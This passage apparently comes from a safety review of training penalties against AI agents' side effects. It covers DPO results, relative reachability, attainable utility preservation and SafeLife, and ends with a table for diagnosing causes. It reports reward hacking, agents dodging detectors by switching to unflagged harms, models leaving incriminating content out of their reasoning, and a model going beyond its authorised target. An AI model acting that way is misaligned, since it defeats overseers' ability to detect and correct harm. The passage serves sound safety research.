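Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the wrong examples added nothing to the right ones. That is correct for task success, but DPO cut unconfirmed calls from 24 to 5 (last column) while lowering success by about 17 points. The wrong examples also suppressed harmless behaviour that resembled them. One type of pair discouraged completing items one at a time when a single call would do, and under unlikelihood training the model's success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

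The results may be weak partly because the wrong steps came from rules and wasteful scripts, not from the model. After the first round of fine-tuning, the model gave these steps about a thousandth of their original probability per token, so there was little left to suppress. A reinforcement learning penalty, by contrast, acts on mistakes the model still makes.

Every version trained only on the correct examples asked for confirmation less reliably in the shop than the untrained model did, although the same rule applied there. These versions seem to have learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. Writing each tool's effect into its description and renaming some of the tools during training lowered the count only from 24 to 19. Training on examples of declining led some models to do less of everything. One 3-billion-parameter model went from about six calls per shop task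 to almost none, and it succeeded half as often.

This supports repairing an ignored harm by teaching with examples of good conduct, but only in situations close to those where the harm occurs. The models were small and the study involved no reinforcement learning, so it gives little evidence about whether such habits persist through training on task reward.

### Penalties for side effects in general

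Before language-model agents, researchers hoped to avoid listing harms by penalising any large change to the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state departs from it. Besides the example of a vase in a robot's path, they consider a robot that must break eggs to make an omelette. The penalty's weight must be large enough to stop the robot from breaking the vase to save a few steps, but small enough that making the omelette is still worth the penalty. The threshold condition applies here too, with a single weight for all harms.

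Their measure, relative reachability, is

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where s is the actual state, s′ the baseline, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x and falls towards 0 the longer it would take to get there. The penalty therefore measures how many options the agent has closed off. A simpler measure, which asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

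If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, for example by taking a dish off a restaurant's conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, though they tested this only on small grids.

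*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changes in how well it could pursue a set of other goals, rather than in which states it could reach. The penalty is the average change across those goals, compared with doing nothing. According to the abstract reprinted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the goals were random.

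*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provided a harder test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, while fragile green patterns nearby do not affect its reward. When an agent was trained on reward alone, the damage it caused fell by 30% to 50% early in training as it learned to concentrate on its goals. After that it became more efficient but no safer, as one would expect when reward mostly ignores a harm. Reward did favor some of the damage, though, because in some levels the shortest way out leads through the green cells.

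Penalising agents for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced the damage but nearly always reduced performance too. At higher penalty weights, the agents stopped completing their goals. In levels where new cells appear at random, the penalised agent tended to destroy the source of the cells rather than let them grow.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal that the agent derived from random exploration. Side effects fell to 28%, about 75%, 63% and 39% of their level under plain training. Reward matched or exceeded that of plain training in every task except the third, where it was lower and episodes took about 780 steps instead of 472. Raising the penalty weight fivefold made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made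 the agent stop moving.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but accepts any scoring function and adjusts the penalty weight as the agent operates, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. Li and Shi instead penalised only specific, checkable acts, so their method misses anything not on the list. A general penalty covers more, but someone still has to define "doing nothing" on a machine that other people are using. Wainwright and Eckersley also point out that a driver who compares each action with doing nothing might take their hands off the wheel.

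### How a repair can mislead

Training can reinforce harms that the detector misses. Suppose the detector flags the command that kills a process but not a restart of the whole machine, which also frees the port. With a penalty of 1, killing the process earns −0.1 and restarting the machine still earns 0.9. The developer would see the kill commands disappear while the damage grew. Checking whether the colleague's job is still running catches both, and a second check that isn't used in training shows whether the model is evading the first. Detectors that read the model's reasoning may also catch less over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

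Closing a loophole stops a shortcut from becoming more common but doesn't make it less common, because the model can keep the habit. A developer who expects an immediate fall will wrongly conclude that the loophole was not the cause. Shen found that a penalty added after the shortcut has become common also works slowly. A better test of the cause is to go back to a checkpoint from before the rise and train two copies, one with the loophole and one without, as Anthropic did with the alignment environments for Mythos 5.

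Agents also cause some damage by accident. The Decoder reports that in a handful of cases, GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories while trying to redefine the variable that holds the directory's location. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. Closing loopholes would not prevent it, but rewarding agents for checking a path before deleting it might.

OpenAI changed many parts of GPT-6 Astra's training at once, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell from these large improvements whether the older model's behaviour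 came from its reward or from its earlier training.

### Reading the response

The table is for cases where the developer changes one thing at a time, counts harms per opportunity, and compares the result with a copy trained from the same checkpoint without the change.

| Change | Response | Likely cause | Where the inference fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the loophole before the harm has spread | The harm no longer rises | Rewarded shortcut | The change also made the task easier, so the agent met fewer obstacles |
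| Close the loophole before the harm has spread | The harm rises anyway | Another loophole, or carry-over from other tasks | A single run may have drifted by chance |
| Close the loophole late | The rise stops but the rate stays high | Rewarded shortcut that has become a habit | Without earlier measurements, an ignored harm with a high starting rate looks the same |
| Remove a group of tasks | The harm becomes rarer in the remaining tasks | Carry-over from the removed tasks | The remaining tasks may simply get more training |
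| Add a small penalty | The rate falls well below its starting level | Ignored harm, or a gap smaller than the penalty | The agent may have switched to a form the detector misses |
| Withdraw a penalty that worked | The harm returns | Rewarded shortcut | Carry-over from other tasks can also bring it back |
| Withdraw a penalty that worked | The harm stays rare | Ignored harm | The agent may have stopped trying a shortcut that still pays |
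| Add examples of good conduct, leave the reward alone | The harm falls and stays low through later reinforcement learning | Ignored harm | Later training may have been too short for a rare shortcut to come back |
| Tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed (inoculation prompting) | Other harms fall while the shortcut remains | Carry-over from the shortcut | The technique works inconsistently across models, so no change proves little |
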